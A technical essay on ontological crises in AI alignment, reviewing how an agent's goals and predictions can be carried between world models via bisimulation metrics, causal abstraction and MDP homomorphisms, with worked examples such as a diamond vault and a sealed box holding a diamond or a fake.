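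They also construct a case in which two states differ only slightly. One leads to a particular outcome with probability ½ + ε, the other with probability ½ − ε. An agent exploring by itself needs on the order of 1/ε² observations to tell the states apart reliably, so halving ε roughly quadruples the number needed. If ε were zero, the agent could never tell them apart. Recordings of the expert would solve the problem quickly, because the expert visits only one of the two states. The recordings again provide information about the expert's goal, which the dynamics don't contain.

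Zweig and Bruna consider avoiding the problem by assuming that states with similar dynamics have similar rewards. Confusing two such states would then make little difference to the reward. But they call the assumption somewhat unnatural, because it would rule out even a simple grid with a reward on only one square. It also fails in the equally ordinary case of an agent that values diamonds but not convincing fakes, which behave similarly.

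### Larger models and later methods

De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc, defined only for one class of models, and computationally intractable for large ones. The corridor's two maps have 40 entries in total. A model with twenty yes-or-no variables has about a million states, so two maps between a pair of such models would have more than two trillion entries. He leaves it to others to handle new sensors or actions, time steps of different lengths, continuous models, and efficient matching of large models with internal structure. Another reader in the forum thread thought the search for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature" because so many philosophical problems were still open. Eight years later, *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they model, cited ontological crises as an especially interesting case of translating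 between models that do not line up, and still treated this as an open problem.

Finding a model's symmetries is hard, but perhaps not hopeless. In *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008) showed that for decision models with rewards, it is about as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same shape. They found symmetries using existing software for comparing graphs, which performs well in the average case. A designer could use such a tool to learn in advance which states a structural method might confuse. Because the tool looks for exact symmetries, it would not find approximate matches like the one between the two corridors.

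More recent work replaces hill-climbing with a calculation that always converges. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between a state *s* of one model and a state *s*′ of another as

*d*(*s*, *s*′) = maxₐ { |*R*₁(*s*, *a*) − *R*₂(*s*′, *a*)| + γ*W*(*P*₁(· | *s*, *a*), *P*₂(· | *s*′, *a*); *d*) }.

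The term with *R*₁ and *R*₂ compares the immediate rewards for an action *a*. *W* is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution over next states into the other, where each amount moved is multiplied by the distance between the two states. The discount factor γ, which is less than 1, gives later differences less weight. The definition is circular because *d* appears on both sides, but it can be solved by setting all distances to zero and applying the formula repeatedly. Each application multiplies the maximum possible error by γ, so the process can't get stuck in a local optimum.

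An agent can then map each new state to the nearest old one and choose the action it would have chosen there. Tao and colleagues prove that if the agent's behaviour was optimal in the old model, its loss in the new one is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between a new state and its match. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 20. De Blanc offers no such guarantee about the agent's choices. A "lax" version of the metric also allows the two models to have different actions, if those can be suitably mapped too.

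However, the formula needs *R*₂, the rewards in the new model. These are available when an engineer moves a robot from a simulator to the real world with the same task, but they are missing in an ontological crisis. If we leave rewards out of both models, the calculation starts at zero and stays there, so every state matches every other. Replacing the difference in rewards with a difference in sensor readings would give something close to de Blanc's criterion with a better algorithm. But the camera in the vault shows the same picture in every state, so all the distances there would still be zero.

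*Theory Alignment via a Classical Encoding of Regular Bisimulation* (2022) describes a test for whether two structured planning models align when they use different variables and implement actions differently. The test is also meant to locate any mismatch. For translating goals, this may be more useful than an algorithm that always returns its best mapping, because a designer would learn which parts of the goal need attention. De Blanc's program returned 0.496 for the central square with no indication that anything remained to be decided.

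All these methods require somebody to know the states of both models. *BIFROST* (2026), which is about moving robots from simulation to reality, criticizes earlier work on bisimulation across models for this requirement. It extends bisimulation to a latent space that a network learns from observations, and trains on paired data from the two domains. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also relies on cases that both models describe, and defines a linear ontology translation as a linear function that turns one model's description of each case into the other's. Such pairs can distinguish between mappings that fit the structure equally well. A single reliable pair would settle whether *P* is the diamond, but whoever supplied it would need to be able to tell the diamond from the glass.

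## When does a mapping preserve predictions?

De Blanc's score measures how far a mapping falls short of perfect, but it doesn't establish what a perfect mapping would guarantee. Two models can agree at three levels of strictness. At the weakest level, they agree about what the agent will observe if it only watches. At the next, they agree about what it will observe after any sequence of actions. At the strictest, they also agree about the result of an *intervention* on an internal variable, which means setting the variable to a chosen value instead of letting the model compute it.

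*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example of the difference between predicting from observation and predicting the effect of an action. Doctors once thought that total blood cholesterol was important for heart disease risk, and they ran trials that used diets to change it. Some trials found that raising it lowered the risk, while others found that raising it increased the risk. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which harms the heart, and HDL, which protects it. Among people who eat as usual, the total might still predict disease fairly well, as long as LDL and HDL keep their usual proportions. But it cannot predict the effect of a diet, because two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart.

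### Forecasts after any sequence of actions

De Blanc's matrices make it possible to say exactly when two models agree about actions. As before, *T* gives the transitions, *A* the sensor readings and φ the map from new states to old, with subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new. Two conditions are enough:

*A*₀φ = *A*₁, and φ*T*₁ˣ = *T*₀ˣφ for every action *x*.

The condition on *A* is that a new state and its translation give the same sensor readings. The condition on *T* is that acting and translating commute, meaning the result is the same whichever the agent does first.

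The proof is by induction. Let *p*ₖ be the new model's probabilities for its states after *k* actions, and *q*ₖ the old model's. The old model starts from the translated belief, so *q*₀ = φ*p*₀. Suppose that *q*ₖ = φ*p*ₖ after *k* actions. The next action then gives

*q*ₖ₊₁ = *T*₀ˣ*q*ₖ = *T*₀ˣφ*p*ₖ = φ*T*₁ˣ*p*ₖ = φ*p*ₖ₊₁,

so the equality survives any number of actions. The old model's forecast of the sensor reading is *A*₀*q*ₖ = *A*₀φ*p*ₖ = *A*₁*p*ₖ, which is the new model's forecast.

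Unlike de Blanc's score, these conditions involve no return trip to the new model, so a mapping can meet them and still score badly. Suppose the new model adds a hidden switch to the four-square corridor. The switch is permanently on or off and affects neither movement nor sensors. A mapping that ignores the switch preserves every forecast but scores at least 16 bits, because the return trip cannot recover the switch's position. The five-square corridor scored only 9.9 bits, although its forecasts do change. A designer who cares only about predictions should test the two conditions directly.

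When φ returns probabilities, the conditions guarantee that the two models agree on advance forecasts of single readings, but not on forecasts of whole sequences or forecasts that take earlier readings into account. Suppose that in the new model a lamp flashes red or green at random every second, while in the old model it always flashes the same colour and the agent doesn't know which. The new model has one state, and φ sends it to "always red" and "always green" with probability ½ each. Both conditions hold, and both models give red a probability of ½ at any particular second. But the old model gives ten reds in a row a probability of ½, and the new one gives it 1 in 1,024. If φ sends every new state to a single old state, the models agree on these other forecasts too, because each reading then raises or lowers the probability of a new state and its translation equally.

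### How errors grow

In practice, the conditions will usually hold only approximately. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If, for every new state and every action, acting and then translating gives a distribution within ε of the one given by translating and then acting, then the two forecasts are at most *k*ε apart after *k* actions.

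To see why, let *d*ₖ be the distance between *q*ₖ and φ*p*ₖ, with *d*₀ = 0. Applying the same transition matrix to two distributions never moves them further apart, so after the next action the existing error is still at most *d*ₖ. The failure to commute adds at most ε. So *d*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *d*ₖ + ε, and the distance after *k* steps is at most *k*ε. If the sensor readings also differ by up to δ, they add at most δ, once, at the end.

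Errors can come close to this limit. Suppose that in the old model a machine never breaks, while in the new one it has a 1% chance of breaking permanently at each step. After ten steps the forecasts differ by 9.6 percentage points, against a limit of 10. After a hundred steps they differ by 63 points, and the limit of 100 is uninformative because no two probabilities can differ by more than that. For the corridor, ε is about ½, so the limit is useless after two steps. Errors stay small if the influence of past states tends to fade in the old model. If each step at least halves the distance between any two distributions, the total error never reaches 2ε.

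The two conditions imply that every state in the new model has the same forecasts as some state, or mixture of states, in the old model. If the new model contains a state whose forecasts no mixture of old states can reproduce, no exact mapping φ exists. The new model of the corridor contains such a state, so no search could have found an exact mapping for it.

I think this limits what exact preservation can offer in an ontological crisis. Agents often replace a model because it predicted something wrongly, so the two models must disagree about something observable. An exact mapping is possible when the agent only encodes the same world differently, or adds distinctions that don't affect its observations. After a real discovery, a designer can hope for at most a small ε, or exact agreement in a restricted range of situations.

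### Interventions on internal variables

Two models can make the same predictions about every action and still work differently inside. The difference matters to anyone who wants to read or edit an AI system's model, because they need to know what its internal variables do.

A *causal model* consists of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. Let *L* be a fine (low-level) model and *H* a coarse (high-level) one. A mapping τ turns states of *L* into states of *H*, and a second mapping ω turns interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. *H* is an *exact transformation* of *L* if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

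τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)),

where Run gives the values of all the variables after the intervention. This is commuting again: intervening in the fine model and translating the result must match translating the intervention and running the coarse model. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the definition for models with probabilities, where the two sides are distributions.

They also require ω to respect the order of interventions, so that adding to a fine intervention can only add to its coarse counterpart. Suppose the coarse model keeps only the sum of two variables, and the first equals 1. Fixing the second at 0 makes the sum 1, and fixing the first at 0 as well makes the sum 0. The second fine intervention adds to the first, but their coarse counterparts, "fix the sum at 1" and "fix the sum at 0", contradict each other.

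One theorem explains why total cholesterol fails as a coarse variable. Suppose *n* fine variables affect *m* others linearly, and the coarse model contains only the average of each group. This model works if each of the *n* variables has the same total effect, *a*, on the *m* variables. The average of the affected group then equals *an*/*m* times the average of the causes, plus noise, however the causes are distributed. (The published theorem omits the *n*.) LDL and HDL don't meet this condition because their effects have opposite signs, so total cholesterol has no single effect.

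Beckers and Halpern (2018) show in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformation is too permissive. If the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, and each model has one possible starting condition, two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other. In a less extreme example, two models have the same two variables. In one model the second variable copies the first, and in the other they are independent. If the only interventions allowed are setting the first variable in the copying model and setting both variables to the same value in the other, the two models always agree. Each is then an exact transformation of the other, although only one contains a causal link.

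Someone who chooses ω separately from τ can use it to hide a difference between the models. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. An intervention *i* leaves a certain set of fine states possible. If τ maps that set to exactly the coarse states that some intervention *j* leaves possible, then ω(*i*) = *j*. Otherwise ω(*i*) is undefined. They also require τ to reach every coarse state. In the example, τ leaves every state unchanged, so ω has to map "set the first variable" to itself, which reveals the difference between the models.

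Their strictest definition, *constructive abstraction*, also requires each coarse variable to have its own group of fine variables, which alone determine its value. The groups can't overlap, but some fine variables may belong to no group. This lets a person identify the part of the fine model that corresponds to a given concept.

### A circuit inside a small network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) works through an example based on a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does.

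A circuit of XNOR gates, which output 1 if their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, solves the task. The inputs *A*₁ to *A*₄ are each 0 or 1. The circuit computes *B*₁ = XNOR(*A*₁, *A*₂), *B*₂ = XNOR(*A*₃, *A*₄) and *C* = XNOR(*B*₁, *B*₂).

The fine model is a neural network with four inputs, two layers of four hidden units and one output. Each unit takes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. In the first hidden layer, one pair of units computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), which add up to *u* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂|. The other pair does the same for *x*₃ and *x*₄, giving *v* = |*x*₃ − *x*₄|. The remaining layers compute

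*Y* = ReLU(|*u* − *v*| − 0.99(*u* + *v*)).

The network's inputs correspond to the circuit's inputs. *B*₁ corresponds to the first pair of hidden units and is 1 if the two units are equal. *B*₂ corresponds to the second pair in the same way. *C* corresponds to *Y* and is 1 if *Y* is zero. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer.

| *u* | *v* | *Y* | *C* according to the network | *B*₁ | *B*₂ | *C* according to the circuit |
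|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table also covers interventions on the hidden units, because those units affect *Y* only through *u* and *v*. For example, the input (1, 0, 1, 1) contains one pair that differs and one that matches, so both models give *C* = 0. If we set the first two hidden units to zero, *u* becomes 0 and *C* becomes 1. Setting *B*₁ to 1 in the circuit also changes *C* to 1.

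However, this works only for values that the hidden units can take when the inputs are 0 or 1. If we set the first two units to (1, 1), they are equal, so *B*₁ should be 1. But *u* is then 2, and if the second pair of inputs matches, *Y* = 0.02 and the network gives *C* = 0 where the circuit gives 1. The mapping therefore has to leave *B*₁ undefined for (1, 1). Someone who edits the network by setting hidden units to values outside their normal range has no guarantee that it will still match the circuit.

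### Same answers, different variables

Geiger and colleagues also describe a second circuit. It has the same inputs, but its internal variables are *D*₁ = XNOR(*A*₁, *A*₂) and *D*₂, which computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output *C* copies *D*₂. The two circuits give the same answer for all 16 inputs, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish them. Their states also translate one-to-one, with *B*₁ = *D*₁ and *B*₂ = XNOR(*D*₁, *D*₂).

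The two circuits respond differently to interventions. In the original circuit, flipping *B*₁ always flips the answer. In the second circuit, changing *D*₁ never affects the answer, because nothing depends on *D*₁. Setting *D*₂ determines the answer for all inputs, but setting only *B*₁ or only *B*₂ does not.

To imitate "*B*₁ = 0" in the second circuit, we have to set *D*₁ to 0 and change *D*₂'s rule so that it is 1 exactly when *A*₃ and *A*₄ differ. (The paper's recipe, which sets *D*₁ to 1 and makes *D*₂ equal XNOR(*A*₃, *A*₄), imitates "*B*₁ = 1" instead.) The second circuit is an exact match for the first if interventions can change rules in this way, but not if they can only fix variables at constant values.

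Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept the broader standard for saying that a system implements an algorithm, but they concede that a match under it may explain little. Suppose a child who has learned the task with shapes and faces now sees shapes and arrows. If the child has something like *B*₂, which detects sameness in the second pair, we would expect the skill to carry over. A match that depends on rewriting rules gives much less reason to expect this. To read an AI's model, I would want the narrower standard, or at least an explicit list of the permitted interventions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on the complexity of the translation.

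The second circuit also shows that a variable can carry the right information and still be a poor match. We could read *B*₁ from *D*₁ with perfect accuracy. A better test is the *interchange intervention*, which runs a model on one input while fixing an internal variable at the value it would have for another input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats this test as central to studying neural networks. The accuracy of a mapping is the share of these tests in which the two models give the same output. If we match *B*₁ with *D*₁ and choose the inputs at random, the accuracy is only 50%, because the original circuit changes its answer whenever the two inputs have different values of *B*₁, which is half the time, and the second circuit never changes its answer.

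Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider a model whose variables are grouped into blocks, one for each concept. They prove that a change of variables preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks if it recodes each block separately and then, at most, moves variables to new positions. The mapping has to keep track of any such move. Any other one-to-one change breaks at least one of these abstractions. The second circuit does not meet this condition because *D*₂ mixes *B*₁ with *B*₂.

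Mixing blocks does not always break a particular abstraction. Suppose each block contains two bits, and the coarse model records only whether the bits in each block are equal. A change that flips both bits of the first block whenever the third bit is 1 mixes the blocks, but it does not change whether the bits in either block are equal, so the abstraction still holds.

### Approximate and learned abstractions

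Few useful coarse models are exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a model of El Niño that other researchers learned from maps of wind and sea temperature in the Pacific. The model reduced each map to a single variable, and one value of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño. However, its predictions were only roughly right.

The error is the largest distance between the results of the two routes in the exact transformation equation, over all permitted interventions and background conditions. If the error is zero, the abstraction is exact. The user has to decide how to measure distance between coarse states, because an error in one variable may matter more than an error in another.

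The worst case can be too pessimistic. In principle, somebody could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will not do that. Beckers and colleagues therefore offer another measure that averages over the ways a coarse intervention is likely to happen. This seems reasonable for a heater but is riskier for an agent that chooses its own methods, because the agent may prefer a method that was rare in the data used to calculate the average.

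Finding an abstraction is harder than checking one. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) say in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* that methods for learning a mapping between a fine and a coarse model typically need information about both models. Their own method looks for both the mapping and the coarse model, but it needs assumptions about the structure of the fine model. One of these is similar to assuming that some observed variables each depend on only one latent variable.

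Zaghw and colleagues tested whether an intervention can move from one learned model to another. They generated artificial data from two pairs of numbers and trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct it. Each code had two blocks. Using labelled examples, they found the smallest edit to a block of one network's code that would set a chosen number to a new value. They then translated this edit into another network's code, using a simple map fitted to inputs that both networks had encoded.

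The second network's output was close to what the data-generating process would have produced with only that number changed. The normalised error was between 0.009 and 0.012, compared with about 0.008 when the same networks reconstructed an input. But only four of the ten additional networks reconstructed their inputs well enough to be included, and the networks' two-block design matched the data-generating process.

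## When does a mapping preserve goals?

A change of model can preserve a goal to different degrees. Suppose the vault's owner assigns a utility of 1 to the diamond being in the vault, 0.25 to its being in a robber's pack (the police might catch him) and 0 to its being out of the country. After a change of model, the agent's translated goal assigns these outcomes utilities of 1, 0.75 and 0.

The strictest standard for a translated goal is that it gives the *same ranking of all plans* as the original. The owner's goal and the translated goal fail this standard because they put the outcomes in the same order but disagree about gambles. The owner's goal assigns 0.25 to a plan that leaves the diamond with the robber and 0.5 to a plan with even chances of the vault and a foreign country. The translated goal assigns 0.75 to the robber plan and 0.5 to the gamble, so the agent wrongly prefers the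 robber plan. If plans can produce any mixture of outcomes, two utility functions *U* and *V* rank all plans alike only if *V* = *aU* + *b*, with *a* positive, because every outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst. Two functions that rank plans alike must agree on the odds of that gamble, and those odds determine the outcome's utility once the utilities of the best and worst outcomes are set.

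A weaker standard is that both goals have the *same best plan*. If the agent can keep the diamond in the vault for certain, doing so is best under both goals. But if its only options are the robber plan and the gamble, the two goals have different best plans, so whether a translation meets this standard depends on what the agent can do.

The weakest standard is a *small loss*. The loss is the original utility of the best available plan minus the original utility of the plan that the translated goal selects. With only the robber plan and the gamble available, the loss is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

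### Carrying a goal to a coarser model

De Blanc's formula *U*(φ(*s*)) takes a goal from the model that φ maps into and applies it to the model that φ maps from. If φ maps a fine model to a coarse one, the formula can transfer any goal stated in the coarse model to the fine one. Transferring a goal from the fine model to the coarse one can fail. This direction matters when an agent simplifies its model to save computation, or when people care about a difference between states that the agent's model merges.

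Let *U* be a utility function on the fine model, and let φ send each fine state to one coarse state. The goal carries over if some function *W* on the coarse states satisfies *W*(φ(*s*)) = *U*(*s*) for every fine state *s*. Such a *W* exists exactly when *U* gives the same utility to any two states that φ merges.

To prove this, suppose *W* exists and φ merges *s* with *s*′. Then *U*(*s*) = *W*(φ(*s*)) = *W*(φ(*s*′)) = *U*(*s*′). Conversely, if *U* is constant within each group of merged states, we can define *W* of each coarse state as the utility its group shares. If two merged states differ in utility by *g*, every *W* is wrong by at least *g*/2 for at least one of them.

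When φ returns probabilities, *U* must equal the average of *W* over the coarse states that φ might return. In the five-square corridor, φ sends the central square to either old middle square with probability ½, so the central square's utility must be the average of its two neighbours' utilities. The goal of standing on the central square doesn't meet this condition. It gives the central square a utility of 1 and its neighbours 0, so both old middle squares must be worth 0, which makes their average 0 instead of the required 1.

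Consider a box that locks permanently once something is inside. The agent can put in either a diamond or a fake, and no sensor reading will ever differ between the two. The fine model has three states (empty, diamond and fake), and the coarse model has two (empty and full). Mapping both diamond and fake to full preserves forecasts exactly. Both stones give the same readings, and translating before or after an action gives the same coarse state, because adding either stone turns an empty box into a full one. Each fine state also has only one translation, so the two models give the same predictions even for whole sequences of readings.

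The owner's goal assigns 1 to the diamond and 0 to the fake, and *W*(full) cannot equal both. Suppose the designer chooses ½, and the diamond plan loses 0.01 because the diamond is further away. In the coarse model, the diamond plan is then worth 0.49 and the fake plan 0.5, so the agent puts in the fake, and the owner gets 0 instead of 0.99. Changing *W*(full) would not help, because it would raise or lower the value of both plans equally. The agent would also never observe anything that showed a mistake.

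The merging condition is stricter than necessary if the agent cannot affect which of the merged states occurs. Suppose a supplier fills the box, and the stone is genuine half the time whatever the agent does. *W*(full) = ½ is wrong for every individual box, but it gives every plan the correct expected utility, so it ranks all plans correctly. The value ½ is no longer correct once the agent can choose between suppliers.

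### Homomorphisms of Markov decision processes

Many goals concern a course of events instead of one final state. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and each step brings a reward *R*(*s*, *a*). A reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its *value* is the expected sum of discounted rewards.

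A *homomorphism* maps one MDP onto another, called its *image*, which is usually smaller. It consists of a function *f* on states and, for each state *s*, a function *g*ₛ on actions. Van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020), in *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, give the two conditions it must meet:

1. The reward for action *g*ₛ(*a*) in state *f*(*s*) of the image equals *R*(*s*, *a*).
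2. The probability that this action leads to a state *x* of the image equals the total probability that *a* leads from *s* to any of the states that *f* sends to *x*.

The reward condition is the merging condition again, and the probability condition is a form of commuting. The functions *g*ₛ are new, and they let an action have different names in different states.

For example, suppose an agent in the five-square corridor gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends at either end. Folding the corridor in half leaves three states: the ends, the squares next to them, and the centre. "Left" becomes "outwards" in the left half and "inwards" in the right half. At the centre, both actions become "outwards". This mapping meets both conditions. If only the right end brought a reward, the fold would merge two states with different rewards, so the reward condition would fail.

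The best policy in the image gives a best policy in the original. To prove this, let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then acting as well as possible. We can calculate it by starting with zero for every pair and repeatedly applying

*Q*ₖ₊₁(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*ₖ(*s*′, *a*′),

where the sum runs over next states *s*′ and the maximum over actions *a*′. Suppose that after *k* rounds, every state and action has the same number as its counterpart in the image. The next round adds equal rewards. The merged next states have equal maxima, and their total probability is the same in both models, so the sums are equal too. The numbers therefore agree after every round and in the limit. An action is best in *s* exactly when its counterpart is best in *f*(*s*). To *lift* a policy, the agent looks up the best action in the image and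 takes any action that corresponds to it. In the folded corridor, it walks outwards, and from the centre it may go either way.

However, some policies have no counterpart in the image. For example, "always step right" means "inwards" in one half of the corridor and "outwards" in the other. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) proves that a policy has the same value in the image as in the original model if it treats merged states alike. A homomorphism therefore preserves the best policy. It also preserves the ranking of the policies that the image can express.

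Ravindran and Barto proved the lifting result for finite models in 2001. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023) extended it to continuous states and actions, which robots need. The finite method of lifting a policy does not work in the continuous case, so the paper constructs the lifted policy with tools from functional analysis.

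### States that are only nearly alike

Exact matches are rare. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, generated random MDPs with 100 states and found no two states with identical action values. They therefore studied mappings that merge two states if *Q*\* differs between them by at most ε for every action. The coarse model averages the rewards and transitions of the states in each group. The agent finds the best policy there and follows it in the original. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most

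2ε/(1 − γ)².

To see why, let Δ be the largest difference between an action's value in the coarse model and its true value. Averaging over a group contributes at most ε to this difference, and errors about the next states contribute at most γΔ. So Δ ≤ ε + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate the action it picks by up to Δ and underrate the best one by up to Δ, so each choice loses at most 2Δ in value. Over all steps, the discounted losses add up to at most 2Δ/(1 − γ).

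| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible value | 10 | 100 |
| Bound on the loss | 200ε | 20,000ε |
| Bound when ε = 0.001 | 0.2 | 20 |
| ε at which the bound becomes useless | 0.05 | 0.005 |

An agent with γ = 0.99 looks about ten times as far ahead as one with γ = 0.9. For the same ε, it might lose 20% of the highest possible value instead of 2%.

Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound allows. Abel and colleagues tested a small taxi problem with 626 states and γ = 0.95. With ε between 0.02 and 0.025, merging reduced the number of states without lowering the policy's value, although the bound at 0.02 allows a loss of 16 out of a possible 20. Beyond 0.025, the value fell suddenly. Abel and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a taxi that can't deliver its passenger earns nothing. In the random MDPs, where many policies are nearly as good as the best, the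 value declined smoothly. So a mapping that discards a little too much may harm an agent with one specific goal far more than an agent that many outcomes would satisfy.

A mapping can also merge states with similar forecasts, where the rewards and the probabilities of reaching each coarse state differ by at most ε. The guarantee from Abel and colleagues is much weaker here because its bound on the loss grows with the number of states. For 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 180, which is uninformative because no policy can be worth more than 10.

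Measuring the whole difference between two forecasts at once gives a better bound. We saw that if acting and translating commute to within ε, the forecasts are at most *k*ε apart after *k* actions. If translation leaves rewards unchanged, the expected reward at that step is also wrong by at most *k*ε. The discounted sum of these errors is at most γε/(1 − γ)², which is 90ε for γ = 0.9 and 9,900ε for γ = 0.99. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2026) proves a similar bound that also allows the rewards to differ.

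*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) bounds how much an agent can lose in one episode by treating merged states as one. It also shows that the bound is tight up to a constant factor, so there may be little room for improvement in the worst case.

### Keeping the best plan without the forecasts

A homomorphism preserves predictions of rewards and of coarse states, but it can discard everything else. In another test problem from Abel and colleagues, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid 10 squares high and 4 wide, and gets a reward only in the top row. Moving up is always best, so the mapping can merge each row into one state without any loss of reward. The coarse model has 10 states instead of 40 and cannot predict which column the agent will be in.

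Majeed and Hutter show that a mapping need not preserve the forecasts of rewards and coarse states either. In their setting, every history of actions and observations counts as a separate state, so the agent is never in the same state twice. After merging, what happens next may depend on the whole history, not just the coarse state, so the coarse process may not be an MDP. They prove that if *Q*\* differs by at most ε between merged pairs of states and actions, the agent can still treat the process as an MDP, solve it and lift the policy, losing at most 4ε/(1 − γ)².

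In the paper's example, an agent tries to reach a target cell in a grid that is roughly symmetrical about its diagonal, so each cell can merge with its mirror image. One cell is then changed so that "up" moves the agent down and "down" moves it up, and the immediate rewards for these two actions are adjusted by exactly enough to make up for the different destinations. The action values stay the same, so the cell can still merge with its mirror image and the lifted policy is still near-optimal. But a person who used the merged model to predict where the agent would go from that cell would get the direction backwards.

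A mapping can merge states of equal value and still fail to preserve the agent's goals. Suppose "left" always earns 1 in one state and "right" always earns 1 in another, the opposite action earns nothing, and the agent never leaves the state it starts in. Both states have the same value under the best policy. If a mapping merges them without renaming the actions, a policy that always chooses "left" is optimal in the first state but earns nothing in the second. Majeed and Hutter note that a deterministic policy found after merging states by value can be arbitrarily bad.

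Like the metric from Tao and colleagues, merging states by action values cannot resolve an ontological crisis, because it requires already knowing the new model's rewards. The resulting mapping also suits only one goal, since a different goal would change the action values and the merged states might no longer match.

*Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the requirements in another way, by making each coarse state a probability distribution over fine states. Let *N* be the matrix with these distributions as rows, and *P* the fine model's transition matrix under some policy. If a coarse transition matrix *P̄* satisfies *P̄N* = *NP*, and the coarse rewards are the corresponding averages of the fine rewards *R*, then the coarse values are also averages of the fine values. This follows from writing the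 fine values as *R* + γ*PR* + γ²*P*²*R* + … and multiplying by *N*, since each *NP*ᵏ equals *P̄*ᵏ*N*. A policy that is best in every fine state is then best in every coarse state too.

Zhao and colleagues prove that suitable coarse matrices exist for all policies if the rows of *N* span all the distributions over next states that the agent's actions can produce. This can require fewer states than a homomorphism. For instance, if one action's outcome is an even mixture of two others, it needs no coarse state of its own. They also describe the condition as necessary, which is too strong. Suppose an agent in a world with two states stays where it is with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise moves to the other state. A single coarse state that averages the two equally satisfies *P̄N* = *NP*, but its one row cannot span the two next-state distributions.

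In the sealed box, this spanning condition would keep the diamond distinct from the fake because the agent can bring about either one. But the method needs the fine model throughout, because the policy chooses its actions in fine states. The coarse model only reduces the computation needed to evaluate the policy.

In tests with 100 fine states, the method reached the best policy when the condition held. With 80%, 50% or 20% of the required coarse states, it did not always reach it, and its performance fluctuated. In a task about moving between four rooms, the condition required as many coarse states as fine ones, so the coarse model was no smaller. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second algorithm for cases where the condition fails. It maximises a policy's coarse value minus a bound on the error, and the policy's true value is guaranteed to be at least this difference.

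There may be other exact conditions. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) defines a class of mappings that includes all homomorphisms and some others. So the lack of a homomorphism between two models does not prove that the goal cannot carry over.

### How optimisation magnifies small errors

The bound from Abel and colleagues requires the ε limit to hold in every merged state. In practice, people usually test a translation on a sample of cases and report the average error, which can be tiny even if the translation is disastrous.

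Suppose there are 1,000 states. The translated utility is exactly right in 999 of them, with values spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The remaining state is a perfect fake, with a true utility of 0 but a translated utility of 1. The average error is 0.001, but an agent that can reach any state will choose the fake and get 0 instead of 0.9.

A weaker optimiser would probably miss the error. Suppose the agent samples *n* states at random with replacement and moves to the one with the highest translated utility.

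| States examined | Chance of choosing the fake | Average translated utility | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Searching more states increases the true utility at first, but beyond about 30 states the true utility falls while the translated utility keeps rising. A designer who tested this translation with an agent that examined ten states would conclude that it worked well, but a more capable agent using the same translation would almost always choose the fake.

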